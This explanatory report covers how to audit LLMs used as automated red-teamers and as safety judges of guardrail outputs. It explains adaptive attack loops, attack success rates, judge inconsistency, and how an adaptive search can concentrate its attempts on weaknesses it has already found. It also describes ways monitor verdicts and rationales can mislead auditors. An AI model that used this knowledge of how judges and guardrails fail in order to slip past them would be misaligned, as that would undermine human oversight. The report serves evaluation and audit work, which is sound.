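# Explaining and auditing large language models used as red-teamers and as judges of guardrail outputs

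## What do LLM red-teamers and judges do, and who has to check their work?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Companies run customer-service chats, search tools and office assistants on LLMs. Nobody can predict everything a customer may type or the model may answer, so companies add guardrails, which are filters (often smaller models) that check inputs and outputs and block or flag whatever breaks a written policy. Companies also do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the system misbehave before somebody else does. People used to do this by hand, but other LLMs now do much of it, with one model writing the attacks and another judging whether they worked.

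A compliance or audit department might be told that a chatbot failed 4% of 10,000 tests. This is an odd kind of evidence, because models wrote the tests, took them and graded the answers. Anyone who checks a red-team run is in effect auditing an audit, since *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) classes red-teaming as a form of AI auditing.

### The loop

In an automated run, a red-team model writes a prompt, the target (the system under test together with its guardrails) answers, and a judge reads the exchange and returns a verdict. A "positive" verdict always means that the judge found the output harmful, which includes any breach of the company's policy. In an early version, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive.

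Newer systems feed the verdict back. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, a framework from Microsoft Research, spell out one round:

1. The software reads a summary of past results for each category of risk.
2. It picks a category and an attack strategy.
3. It looks for a related case in an existing collection of tests.
4. The red-team model writes a prompt, along with a description of the safe behaviour a good target would show.
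5. The target responds.
6. The judge records whether the target failed, how severe the failure is, how far the damage could spread, how reproducible it looks, how confident the judge is, and on what evidence. It also suggests a follow-up test.
7. The software computes a risk score, saves the full record and starts again with that score in memory.

The choice in step 2 is partly random, using Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide a limited number of trials between following up a known weakness and testing options that remain uncertain. A category where earlier prompts caused serious failures tends to get more prompts.

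A verdict in such a loop counts towards the result and also helps decide which tests get written. A wrong verdict in round 12 can lead the red-teamer to spend the next thirty rounds pursuing a nonexistent weakness, or to abandon a real one. Zhang and colleagues found that different pairings of red-team model and judge can steer the search towards different evidence, and that a model good at writing attacks is not necessarily a reliable judge.

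Red-teaming results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of test goals for which the judge flags misbehavior by the target. An adaptive loop concentrates its attempts where it has already found problems, so Zhang and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate how often failures happen in deployment. An attack success rate of 30%, for example, does not mean that three in ten customers get a harmful answer. The rate also depends on what the tester counts as one attempt and as a success. According to *GreyZone* (2026), an attempt may be a single prompt or a whole sequence of interactions, depending on the red-teaming service and its settings, and any evaluation of such a service needs to define success explicitly.

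### Why people stopped reading every output

Teams use LLMs as red-teamers and judges mostly because there is too much text for people to read and human reviewers are expensive. At ten seconds a reply, one person would need about 1,400 hours to read half a million replies, and a team may want to repeat the exercise after every change to the product. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the bank Capital One, points out that the expense of human annotation limits both the number and the variety of test cases. *Using an LLM as a Judge* (2025), an article by a security vendor's employee for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the price of a qualified human evaluator in specialised fields such as law or medicine at up to hundreds of dollars an hour.

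LLM judges gained acceptance because of evidence that they agree with people, as well as their low cost. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) supplied that evidence by showing that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. The finding concerns preferences between ordinary answers, so it doesn't establish how well a model can judge whether an answer breaks a bank's policy.

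### Three jobs for a judge

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) names benchmarking, automated red-teaming and live guardrailing as the processes that rely on safety judges. Grouping these uses by what happens when the judge is wrong helps someone checking the work.

When the judge scores a red-team run, the prompts are deliberately hostile and no customer is involved. A mistake by the judge distorts the attack success rate and, in an adaptive loop, the choice of later tests.

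A judge can also grade a guardrail's past decisions by comparing stored exchanges with what the policy required. Errors include harmless answers that the guardrail blocked as well as harmful ones that got through. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a test on 215 exchanges between users and a company-information chatbot. Each exchange is labeled with an expected outcome, such as a refusal, and an LLM judge decides whether the actual response matches it. The reported detection rate for policy violations rose from 75%, when the chatbot had written instructions but no guardrails, to about 99% with filters for unsafe content, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and forbidden topics. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they depend on the judge's accuracy. NVIDIA advises running the judge several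 times on the same data and having people label a sample for each policy, especially where the judge's verdicts are inconsistent.

The judge can also be the guardrail. It then reads each exchange while the customer waits, and its verdict takes effect at once, with no time for a second check. If the verdict is wrong, the judge either turns a customer away needlessly or lets through an answer it should have blocked. In the NVIDIA example, all the filters together added about half a second to each answer.

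A company may well buy one model and use it for all of these roles. The Cloud Security Alliance article warns that a judge trained similarly to the model it evaluates may share that model's blind spots. If the same model acts as the live guardrail and later grades that guardrail, high agreement between its decisions and its grades is weak evidence that either is right.

### One record, start to finish

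In an invented example, a bank allows its chatbot to give general information about savings products but not tailored investment advice. To test the category "financial advice", the red-team model writes a message from a 58-year-old customer who has £40,000 saved, hopes to retire at 65, and wants to know which of the bank's two funds to choose. The chatbot describes both funds, says the cautious one is the better fit for somebody seven years from retirement, and ends by saying that none of this is financial advice.

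The output guardrail looks for abuse, personal data and forbidden topics. Savings products are a permitted topic, so the answer passes.

The judge receives the policy, the message and the answer. It returns a positive verdict, medium severity, a confidence of 0.9, and a written explanation called the rationale. According to the rationale, the answer recommends a particular fund based on the customer's age and retirement date, and the disclaimer at the end does not change that. The loop stores the result, and the next round tries a message from a customer asking about moving a pension.

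This record counts as one successful attack in the red-team score and as a miss in a review of the guardrail. If the same judge had been the live guardrail, the customer would have received a refusal.

The bank's compliance officer probably meets the record on a dashboard. The tool in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), for example, sorts findings by severity, maps them to public risk frameworks and exports packages of evidence. On such a screen the officer can expect to see:

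- the customer's message, the chatbot's answer and the guardrail's decision to pass it
- the verdict, with its severity, confidence and rationale
- a label from a risk framework, such as the OWASP Top 10 list of threats to LLM applications
- the attack success rate for the whole run

A good deal may stay out of view:

- why the loop chose this customer and this question, including the earlier verdicts and the random draw behind the choice
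- the judge's exact instructions, model version and settings
- the computation that produced the verdict (the rationale is further text from the same model, and may or may not match it)
- the data the judge learned from
- how often the judge is wrong about questions of this kind
- the harmful answers that the judge passed, which sit among thousands of records nobody opens

Better record-keeping fixes part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues store the prompt, the response, the judge's reasons and quoted evidence, and the source of each test, so that a person or another model can review the decision. But a log does not turn the judge's billions of internal numbers into a reason that a compliance officer can read. People also have to check a sample of the answers the judge passed to find the ones it should have failed.

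### Explainable, auditable, reliable, valid

People use these words loosely, and a judge can have one of the properties while lacking the others.

Explainability concerns why a judge reached a particular verdict. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, defines it as the extent to which a person can get an explanation of a model's output. It adds that the answer to whether a model is explainable is often "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on who is asking. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses "explainability" for "how" and "interpretability" for "why", while the banking paper does the reverse. The "why" sense is the useful one for a judge's verdict, but a team that works with both documents should write down which sense it means.

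A test is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct what happened and check it. This requires an audit trail, meaning records complete enough to do so without help from whoever ran the test. It does not require an explanation. An auditor who has the bank's policy, the exchange and the verdict can ask a qualified person to mark the same answer and compare the results, even if nobody can say how the judge reached its decision. Conversely, a verdict can come with a fluent rationale but no record of which model wrote it or under what instructions.

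Reliability, in the narrow sense, means giving the same verdict each time on the same output. LLMs do not guarantee this because they usually choose each next word partly at random. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, the output may vary even when the input stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to include accuracy, resistance to bias and the auditability of the procedure. A supplier that calls its judge "reliable" therefore needs to say which meaning it intends.

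Validity is whether the judge measures the right thing. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, considers a measurement valid when its scores provide information about the concept being assessed. For example, a judge that flags every answer from the bank's chatbot containing the word "fund" would be perfectly reliable but useless as a test for tailored advice.

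*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this with two numbers. S is the probability that the judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that doesn't change the correct verdict. R is the probability that the judge's verdict changes after an edit that does change the correct verdict. With the bank record, reformatting the answer as bullet points tests S, and deleting the sentence that recommends the cautious fund tests R. Neither number limits the other. A judge that returns "harmful" for every input scores S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so the two numbers have to be kept separate.

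Chen and colleagues tested seven judges at settings where S was at least 0.90. The judges ignored nearly all the irrelevant edits (S = 0.945), but also most of the relevant ones (R = 0.319). The test material was scientific claims that go beyond their evidence, so the 0.319 can't be assumed to hold for safety verdicts. The result does show that a stable judge can be a poor one, and that a supplier's consistency test won't reveal this.

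### Counting the errors

To measure how often a judge is wrong, people label a set of outputs themselves and compare. That set is the calibration set. Suppose the bank's staff label 1,000 chatbot answers and find 100 harmful ones (invented numbers again):

| | Harmful, according to people (100) | Harmless, according to people (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 80 true positives | 45 false positives |
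| **Judge passes it** | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

Four measures come out of the table:

- The true positive rate is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful outputs that the judge passes: 20 of 100, or 20%. The two always add up to 100%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
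- Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct: 80 of 125, or 64%.

When harmless answers outnumber harmful ones nine to one, more than a third of a judge's flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is only 5%. Reporting just one of these figures can therefore mislead readers. NIST says accuracy figures should always come with a clearly defined test set that represents the conditions of real use.

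In practice, an output counts as "truly harmful" if people judged it harmful. Eiras and colleagues, for instance, used the majority vote of three human annotators as the correct label. The fund recommendation belongs in the top left cell if the bank's lawyers call it tailored advice, and in the top right if they consider a remark about "somebody seven years from retirement" general information.

False positives are also easier to find than false negatives. A person who rereads the flagged outputs will catch the false positives, but false negatives look exactly like safe answers. In 2022, Perez and colleagues already treated false negatives as the worse problem and suggested lowering the threshold at which the classifier calls something harmful, which catches more harm but also produces more false alarms.

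### Who checks

Banks have the most settled division of labour, because supervisors have long expected them to control the models they use for credit and capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries and found that the same parties recur.

Model validators, who must be independent of the developers, assess whether a model is sound and suits its purpose. For a judge, that would include building the calibration set and filling in the table above. Compliance staff know the policy, so they should decide whether the judge has interpreted "tailored advice" as the bank means it. Under most of the guidelines, internal audit assesses whether the bank's system of model controls works, which is a different task from regrading the chatbot's answers.

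Outside auditors and supervisors see the evidence last and usually have the least access to it, but they need the most detail. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance for insurance supervisors under which auditors and supervisors are expected to require fuller technical information than customers do. The information a company must legally show them varies by country and sector. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the revised guidance from US bank regulators, does not cover generative AI.

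All of these people may also struggle to understand a judge that comes from a supplier. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

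## Can an automated red-team run be traced and repeated?

A fixed list of test prompts is easy to audit because it exists before the run starts. Anybody can read it, notice which topics are missing, and send the same prompts again. An adaptive red-team run has no such list because the red-team model writes the prompts one at a time, and each depends on the target's earlier answers and the judge's earlier verdicts. In the bank example, the red-team model might never have written a message about a pension if the judge had passed the answer about the two funds.

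An auditor therefore has to ask why the software chose a particular test, what it never tested, and whether a second run would follow the same steps. Good records explain much about the choices but less about what was never tested, and a second run will almost certainly follow different steps.

### How CART chooses a test

CART, the Microsoft Research framework with the seven-step round, is a useful case because Zhang and colleagues built it for auditing and published its selection rules. Their experiments use 12 risk categories and 12 attack strategies. CART first scans every category once, and every fourth round starts from a case in an existing collection. In the remaining rounds, it draws a category by Thompson sampling and pairs it with a random strategy.

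Thompson sampling uses counts of past results to choose which category to test next. For each category, the software records the number of tests so far, n, and the number of failures, f. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), which describes the failure rates that are plausible given those counts, and then tests the category with the highest draw. The distribution is wide after few tests, so a barely tested category can still be chosen.

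Suppose the bank tests only two categories. "Financial advice" has been tested ten times with four failures, and "personal data" has been tested once with none. The next round then has a 36% chance of testing personal data. If the judge had wrongly marked the one personal-data answer as a failure, the chance would be 81%. To explain why round 12 tested personal data, an auditor needs the random draw and every verdict from the previous eleven rounds.

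To make runs traceable, CART writes each round to a file that the software can only add to, copies the records into a database, and logs every call to every model. It makes its own random choices with a generator that starts from a fixed number, called a seed, so the same history always leads to the same choice of category, and an auditor can recompute that choice. It is harder to explain why the red-team model then came up with a 58-year-old who has £40,000, because the log holds only the instructions the model received and the text it produced.

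Each record also has a label showing whether the software replayed a stored case word for word, used one as a starting point, or had the red-team model work without one. In a run of 41 tests with three public collections of harmful requests loaded, only four tests were based on a stored case, so saying that the run "used" those collections could mislead a manager. The software assigns the labels by tracking how it produced each test, not by comparing texts, so a prompt marked as self-generated may still closely resemble a public one.

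### What the run never tried

No red-team run can try every possible prompt. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, and 20 of them described the work as searching a space of prompts too large to ever cover fully. One said that no set of attacks can be called representative, because new ones keep appearing. An auditor can, however, find out which parts of that space a run tested.

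CART sorts its tests into a grid of 12 risks by 9 abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, which makes empty cells easier to spot than cells with only a few tests. In one run of 99 rounds, the opening scan of 12 categories found no weaknesses. One appeared in round 13, and 58 of the 87 tests after the scan went to two categories. The other ten shared 29, so they averaged about four tests each, including the opening scan. At the usual 95% confidence level, four tests without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of around 50% on similar tests. A category may therefore show no failures on the dashboard because the search moved on before running enough tests to find one.

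This concentration also inflates the overall failure rate. Suppose a target fails 40% of tests in one category and 1% in each of nine others. Spreading the tests evenly gives an overall failure rate of 4.9%. A search that runs two-thirds of its tests in the weak category gives about 27% for the same target. Neither number reflects how often customers ask questions that cause failures.

A full grid also proves little if it has the wrong categories. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had samples for every category in a published list of risks, which, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out, assumes that the list is complete. CART's 12 default categories include prompt injection, hallucination and excessive refusal, but none is about regulated financial advice, so a bank that used the defaults could fill every cell without testing the risk its compliance officer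 cares about most. Users can change the categories.

Tests within a category may be near copies of each other. To prevent this, CART shows the red-team model short descriptions of the 12 latest and five highest-scoring prompts, and requires it to vary features such as the persona, language or format. A pattern can still return unnoticed once the prompts that used it are no longer among those described.

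Training a red-team model on its own successes makes the problem worse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, rewarded a model only for successful attacks. Before and after training, the model wrote eight attacks for each of a set of harmful goals, and software measured how much the eight differed in meaning. After 24 training updates, this spread had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original level in three separate runs, while the success rate against an unchanged target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

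The experiment used only 26 goals and one pair of fairly small models, and in two of the runs the variety increased before it fell. The result doesn't apply directly to CART, because CART doesn't retrain its red-team model. But a supplier may well have trained its attacker this way, in which case the attack success rate would go up while the range of attacks shrank.

Some designers make coverage one of the search's goals. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the share of threat categories in which at least one prompt scored above a threshold. This measure exposes a search that keeps finding the same weakness. However, one success is enough to cover a category, and a category in which the target behaves well stays uncovered however many prompts the search tries there. It is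 worth asking a supplier that reports full coverage how many tests it ran in each category.

### Forty-nine runs against one target

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the outcome depends on the choice of red-team model and judge. They kept the target model, Kimi K2.6, fixed and had seven models take turns in both roles, running each of the 49 pairings once. The table gives the range across judges for each red-team model, along with a control in which the judges scored stored prompts without a red-team model.

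| Red-team model | Lowest failure rate (judge) | Highest failure rate (judge) | Average over seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.7% (Gemini) | 27.0% (Kimi) | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.7% (DeepSeek) | 34.0% (GPT) | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.1% (Claude) | 22.0% (Gemini) | 12.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.3% (Grok, Kimi) | 21.7% (GLM) | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% (Claude) | 77.0% (Gemini) | 57.8% |
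| Grok 4.3 | 12.3% (Grok) | 38.7% (GPT) | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.0% (Grok) | 28.8% (DeepSeek) | 21.1% |
| None (fixed prompts) | 0.0% (DeepSeek, Grok) | 5.5% (GLM) | 2.9% |

A compliance officer could have received 8.1% or 77.0% for the same target, depending on which two models the tester had picked.

Each pairing of attacker and judge is a separate search in which the judge's verdicts affect the later prompts, so the seven judges did not mark the same answers. When GPT-5.5 writes the attacks, the failure rate is 27.7% with Claude as judge and 77.0% with Gemini. Gemini may be stricter, or its early verdicts may have led GPT-5.5 to weaknesses that the other run never reached, and the table can't distinguish between these explanations.

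The choice of red-team model matters more than the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues attribute 73.9% of the variation in the matrix to the red-team model, 5.6% to the judge, and 20.5% to particular pairings of the two. Because they ran each pairing only once, the 20.5% also includes any variation between repeated runs of the same pairing.

In the control, which removes the search, all seven judges scored Kimi's answers to the same stored prompts, and the failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the high adaptive rates do not come from judges that flag everything, which seems right. It is weaker evidence that the judges agree on difficult cases. The collection holds 76 cases, so 5.5% is about four answers, and judges have few chances to disagree when nearly every answer is harmless. They are likely to disagree on borderline behaviour, which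 is what an adaptive search looks for.

A peer review comes closer to testing this. Six models reviewed 282 exchanges from a run in which Kimi had been the red-team model, target and judge. The reviewers agreed with Kimi's verdict in 98.9% of the 1,692 reviews and accepted the whole judgment, including the rationale, evidence and stated confidence, in 97.5%. Their scores for the quality of the target's answer differed from Kimi's by about three points out of 100 on average.

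The matrix gives this pairing a failure rate of 17.5%. If the review covered that run, a reviewer that passed every answer would have agreed about 82% of the time, well below the reported 98.9%. Agreement was lower where the verdict requires more interpretation. For tests of whether the target admits uncertainty, reviewers accepted the whole judgment in 89.7% of cases, and their quality scores differed by more than six points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail verdicts hold up better than explanations and risk scores. However, all the reviewers were LLMs and may share Kimi's mistakes. They also saw Kimi's judgment after making their own assessment, which could have influenced how they rated it.

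For the seven runs with GPT-5.5 as red-team model, the average failure rate barely changed between the 225th case (57.73%) and the 285th (57.83%). This shows that the run was long enough for its own average to settle. But the last 60 cases are only a fifth of the total, so even if they had failed 20 points more often than the rest, the average would have risen by only about four points. The stable average also doesn't show that a new run would reach the same failure rate.

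### Why a second run takes another path

An LLM generates text by randomly drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each possible token has a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely one.

A long run is unlikely to repeat exactly, even if each random decision in it usually comes out the same way. *Agentic Security* (2026), on LLMs that test computer systems by trying to break into them, describes two customers who repeated a scan on unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. It explains this with a formula. If a run contains L random decisions, and each comes out the same way twice with probability at most κ, then two runs match completely with probability at most κ^L. If κ is 99%, this upper limit is about 5% for 300 decisions and 0.004% for 1,000. One red-team prompt can easily contain a hundred tokens,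 each a random decision.

Two runs can take different paths and still reach similar findings, so *Agentic Security* urges suppliers to state whether the path or only the findings can be repeated. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs by LLM attackers against one unchanging system. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in its 100 runs. It broke in fully in 56% of those runs, compared with 85% for the most successful model and 25% for the least. A second tester could not expect to reproduce one of those paths, but could check a success rate over 100 runs.

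A handful of runs gives a much rougher figure. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), in which LLM attackers try to trick other AI agents through conversation, repeated six combinations of model and scenario three times each with identical settings. The standard deviation of the success rate across the three runs ranged from zero to 11.5 percentage points. The largest value belonged to a model that averaged 53.3%. Three runs at 40%, 60% and 60% would produce this average and standard deviation.

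Results stop varying between runs when no part of the test involves sampling text from a language model. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes scripted attacks on simulated targets that always respond in the same way. In 40 runs, ten at each of four levels of defence, the counts were identical within each level. The researchers expect the counts to vary once the targets use real language models.

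Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, does not guarantee that a run can be repeated exactly. Anthropic tells developers that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0, and *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) notes that some models do not support that setting.

The reason is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the same sum can come out slightly different when the order of the additions changes. A server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect that order. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the same request is in another batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted on Willison's blog (2025), considers varying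 server load the main reason nearly all hosted models behave this way. Different hardware and numerical precision can also change the output, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users often have no control over either.

These rounding differences are tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they hardly changed tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and mattered most between 0.2 and 0.8. If a judge gives its verdict as a single word, a clear case should therefore get the same verdict every time, but a verdict with a probability near 0.5 can flip because of other customers' traffic. Answers like the one about the two funds are more likely to get such borderline verdicts.

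A company that runs models on its own machines can make their output exactly repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for SGLang, a program for serving models, that does this even when the temperature is above zero. The mode slows the model by about 34% on average.

The supplier of a hosted model can also change it between runs. Cohere, in *Predictable Outputs*, promises the same text for consecutive requests that use the same seed, but warns that updates to the model may break this repeatability. A bank that repeats its spring test in the autumn with identical settings may be testing a different chatbot, using a different judge, or both. The bank could not tell from the results alone whether the chatbot had become safer or the judge more lenient.

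### Running only the judge again

An auditor can test the judge separately from the search by rerunning only the judge on the stored answers. This takes less computation than repeating the whole run, and any difference in the verdicts then comes from the judge. But a judge is a model together with its written instructions, and small changes to the instructions can have large effects.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, applied each version at temperature zero to the same answers from six targets. For the target DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this variation came from wording alone. The rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points among versions that had the same structure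 and style of address and differed only in phrasing. Some of the strictest versions introduced the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while milder ones used "senior AI safety evaluator".

The effect varied by model and type of harm. For GPT-4.1, the whole range was 2.1 points. Verdicts on copyright moved by 39.6 points, while verdicts on harassment did not move, though no version found any harassment to flag. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which wording was right. Still, a supplier who tidies up the judge's instructions between two tests may change the result, even if nobody meant to change the policy.

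Part of any such difference could be ordinary noise. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each judge's agreement with itself when a request is reworded and when the same request is repeated. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and by far the most on the task where judges gave graded scores.

The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a free toolkit from the research organisation RAND, lets a company run checks like these on its own judge. It makes copies of stored answers, some identical to the original and others different only in layout, length or wording. It also rewrites answers so that the correct verdict changes. It then measures how often the judge returns the expected score.

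Dev and colleagues used the toolkit to test four judges on four benchmarks, and no judge did well on all of them. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, scores for identical copies ranged from 38% to 85% across judges. On FORTRESS, which covers national security and public safety, they ranged from 75% to 90%. Because the toolkit counts matches with the expected score, a low figure may reflect consistent error as well as inconsistency. On HarmBench, judges scored lower on average after layout changes (50% to 62%) than after paraphrasing (72%). On FORTRESS, they scored lower after paraphrasing.

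A separate test used records of AI agents at work, half of them edited to contain a violation. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 16 clean records. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and wrongly flagged 4 clean records. Both were 81% accurate, so an overall accuracy figure can hide whether a judge errs mostly by missing harm or by raising false alarms. The samples are small throughout, with ten original answers for each of the other benchmarks, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking judges.

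### Weak agreement on financial advice

The bank's test depends on whether judges can recognise bad advice in a regulated field, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o-Mini's responses to two sets of questions. The first set had 300 questions that asked for advice in regulated industries or for automated decisions about people, for instance on credit scores or hiring. The second had 56 questions about violence, crime and similar topics. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response.

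The researchers report both raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha. Raw agreement is the percentage of matching verdicts, which can be high by chance. For example, two judges that each call 95% of answers safe at random will agree about 90% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. The English-language results were as follows.

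| Question to the judge | Regulated advice and decisions: raw agreement (alpha) | Violence, crime and similar: raw agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% (0.19) | 90.2% (0.78) |
| Does it include warnings? | 82.2% (0.13) | 80.6% (0.52) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1% (0.54) | 77.2% (0.52) |
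| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

The six judges therefore agreed no better than chance on whether advice was safe, even though nearly three-quarters of their verdicts matched. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of the advice unsafe on the ground that an LLM should not give such advice in regulated fields at all. A bank's lawyers might agree with that standard, but the other judges were not obviously wrong, because the prompt asked only whether the response was safe and no written policy defined "safe". A precise policy might increase agreement, but the study did not test this. It also had no human labels to show which judge was right.

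Individual judges were steadier, though in some cases for a bad reason. GPT-4o-Mini was perfectly consistent because it gave all the advice the same safety verdict in all six languages tested, so its verdicts could not separate good advice from bad. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave matching safety verdicts on 78% of comparisons between reworded versions of the same advice, with an alpha of 0.34. In one case it called an English answer safe but the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings that the English also lacked. Vishnubhotla and colleagues left every model at its default temperature, so some of these reversals may be due to random variation rather than language or style.

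The practical danger for a bank is that a supplier will demonstrate a judge on violent or criminal content, where agreement is fairly good, and then sell it for checking financial advice.

### What testers say about it

One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues complained of a "lack of consistency" in LLM judges, whose scores can vary for the same prompt. He thought misclassifications were rare, but said that even an accurate method cannot be trusted if its scores vary like this, because a company that sets a pass mark needs consistent scores. Interviewees also described attacks that work once and then fail on the next attempt, which leaves the tester unsure whether to count them.

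They use LLM judges anyway, because there is so much to judge. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Another wanted people to test a judge on the task at hand before relying on it, and said this scrutiny is missing. Most considered human judgment more trustworthy, but only eight of the 22 reported any human evaluation in their own work, and most of the group had no specific criteria for choosing human evaluators.

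The interviews are better evidence about research than about corporate testing. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part.

### Are human red-teamers any easier to repeat?

Much of this is also true of human testers. A tester's next question depends on the last answer, two testers will try different things, and the same tester will not repeat a month-old session word for word. Wei and colleagues describe manual red-teaming as expensive and hard to reproduce. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, add that human testers can be inconsistent and overlook whole lines of attack. They also say that an attack success rate from an automated run describes a single session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it, so they suggest taking a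 benchmark from a series of runs.

Automated testing is easier to repeat and record than human testing. A company can run the same search 20 times and report the spread of results, which it could hardly ask a team of experts to do. The software can also log every prompt, answer, verdict and random draw, whereas a human tester's notes rarely include the ideas the tester considered and dropped. However, a human tester can answer an auditor's questions about why they tried something, although their memory is imperfect.

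With a full log, an auditor can choose how much of the run to repeat.

| What the auditor does | What stays the same | What could explain a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Has a qualified person mark the stored answers | Prompts and answers | The person and the judge read the policy differently, or one of them made a mistake |
| Runs the judge again on the stored answers | Prompts and answers | Random variation in the judge, new instructions, or a model update |
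| Sends the stored prompts to the target again | Prompts | Any of the judge's variations, or a change in the target's answers |
| Starts a new search | Settings only | All of these, or a search that went somewhere else |

Resending the stored prompts from an adaptive run makes them a fixed test, so results can be compared over time, which adaptive runs alone don't allow. However, the prompts were tuned to the target as it was during the original search. If the company has since fixed those particular failures, the replay results will look good even if new weaknesses have appeared.

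Only the first of these checks works without access to the models. OpenAI had cut off one interviewee's laboratory from its models because the research involved producing harmful content, which broke the terms of use. A company in that position could still have people mark the models' answers if it had kept them.

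## Does the judge's written explanation show why it decided?

Running a judge again shows whether it repeats its verdict, but not why it reached that verdict. Its written rationale seems the natural place to look for the reason. In the bank example, the judge wrote that it gave a positive verdict because the chatbot recommended a fund based on the customer's age and retirement date. A compliance officer would probably accept this explanation, since a careful colleague might have written the same thing.

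That makes the rationale plausible, but it is faithful only if it names the factors that drove the verdict. Suppose the judge flags nearly every answer that mentions a customer's age next to a product name, whether or not the chatbot recommends anything. It would still get this answer right and could write the same rationale. The fault would appear only with a different answer, such as one that mentions the customer's age and then describes both funds without favouring either.

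A compliance file full of rationales can therefore mislead the officer about whether the judge applies the bank's policy. LLMs are good at writing sensible explanations, so four hundred flagged answers would come with four hundred sensible explanations whether or not the policy had much to do with the verdicts.

A rationale that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it, because each token the judge writes depends only on the text before it. If the rationale comes first, it may have influenced the verdict, or the model may in effect have already reached the verdict before writing the rationale.

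### Swapping labels that should not matter

Because nobody can compare a rationale directly with the computation behind a verdict, researchers can instead change something that should be irrelevant and check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions what they changed.

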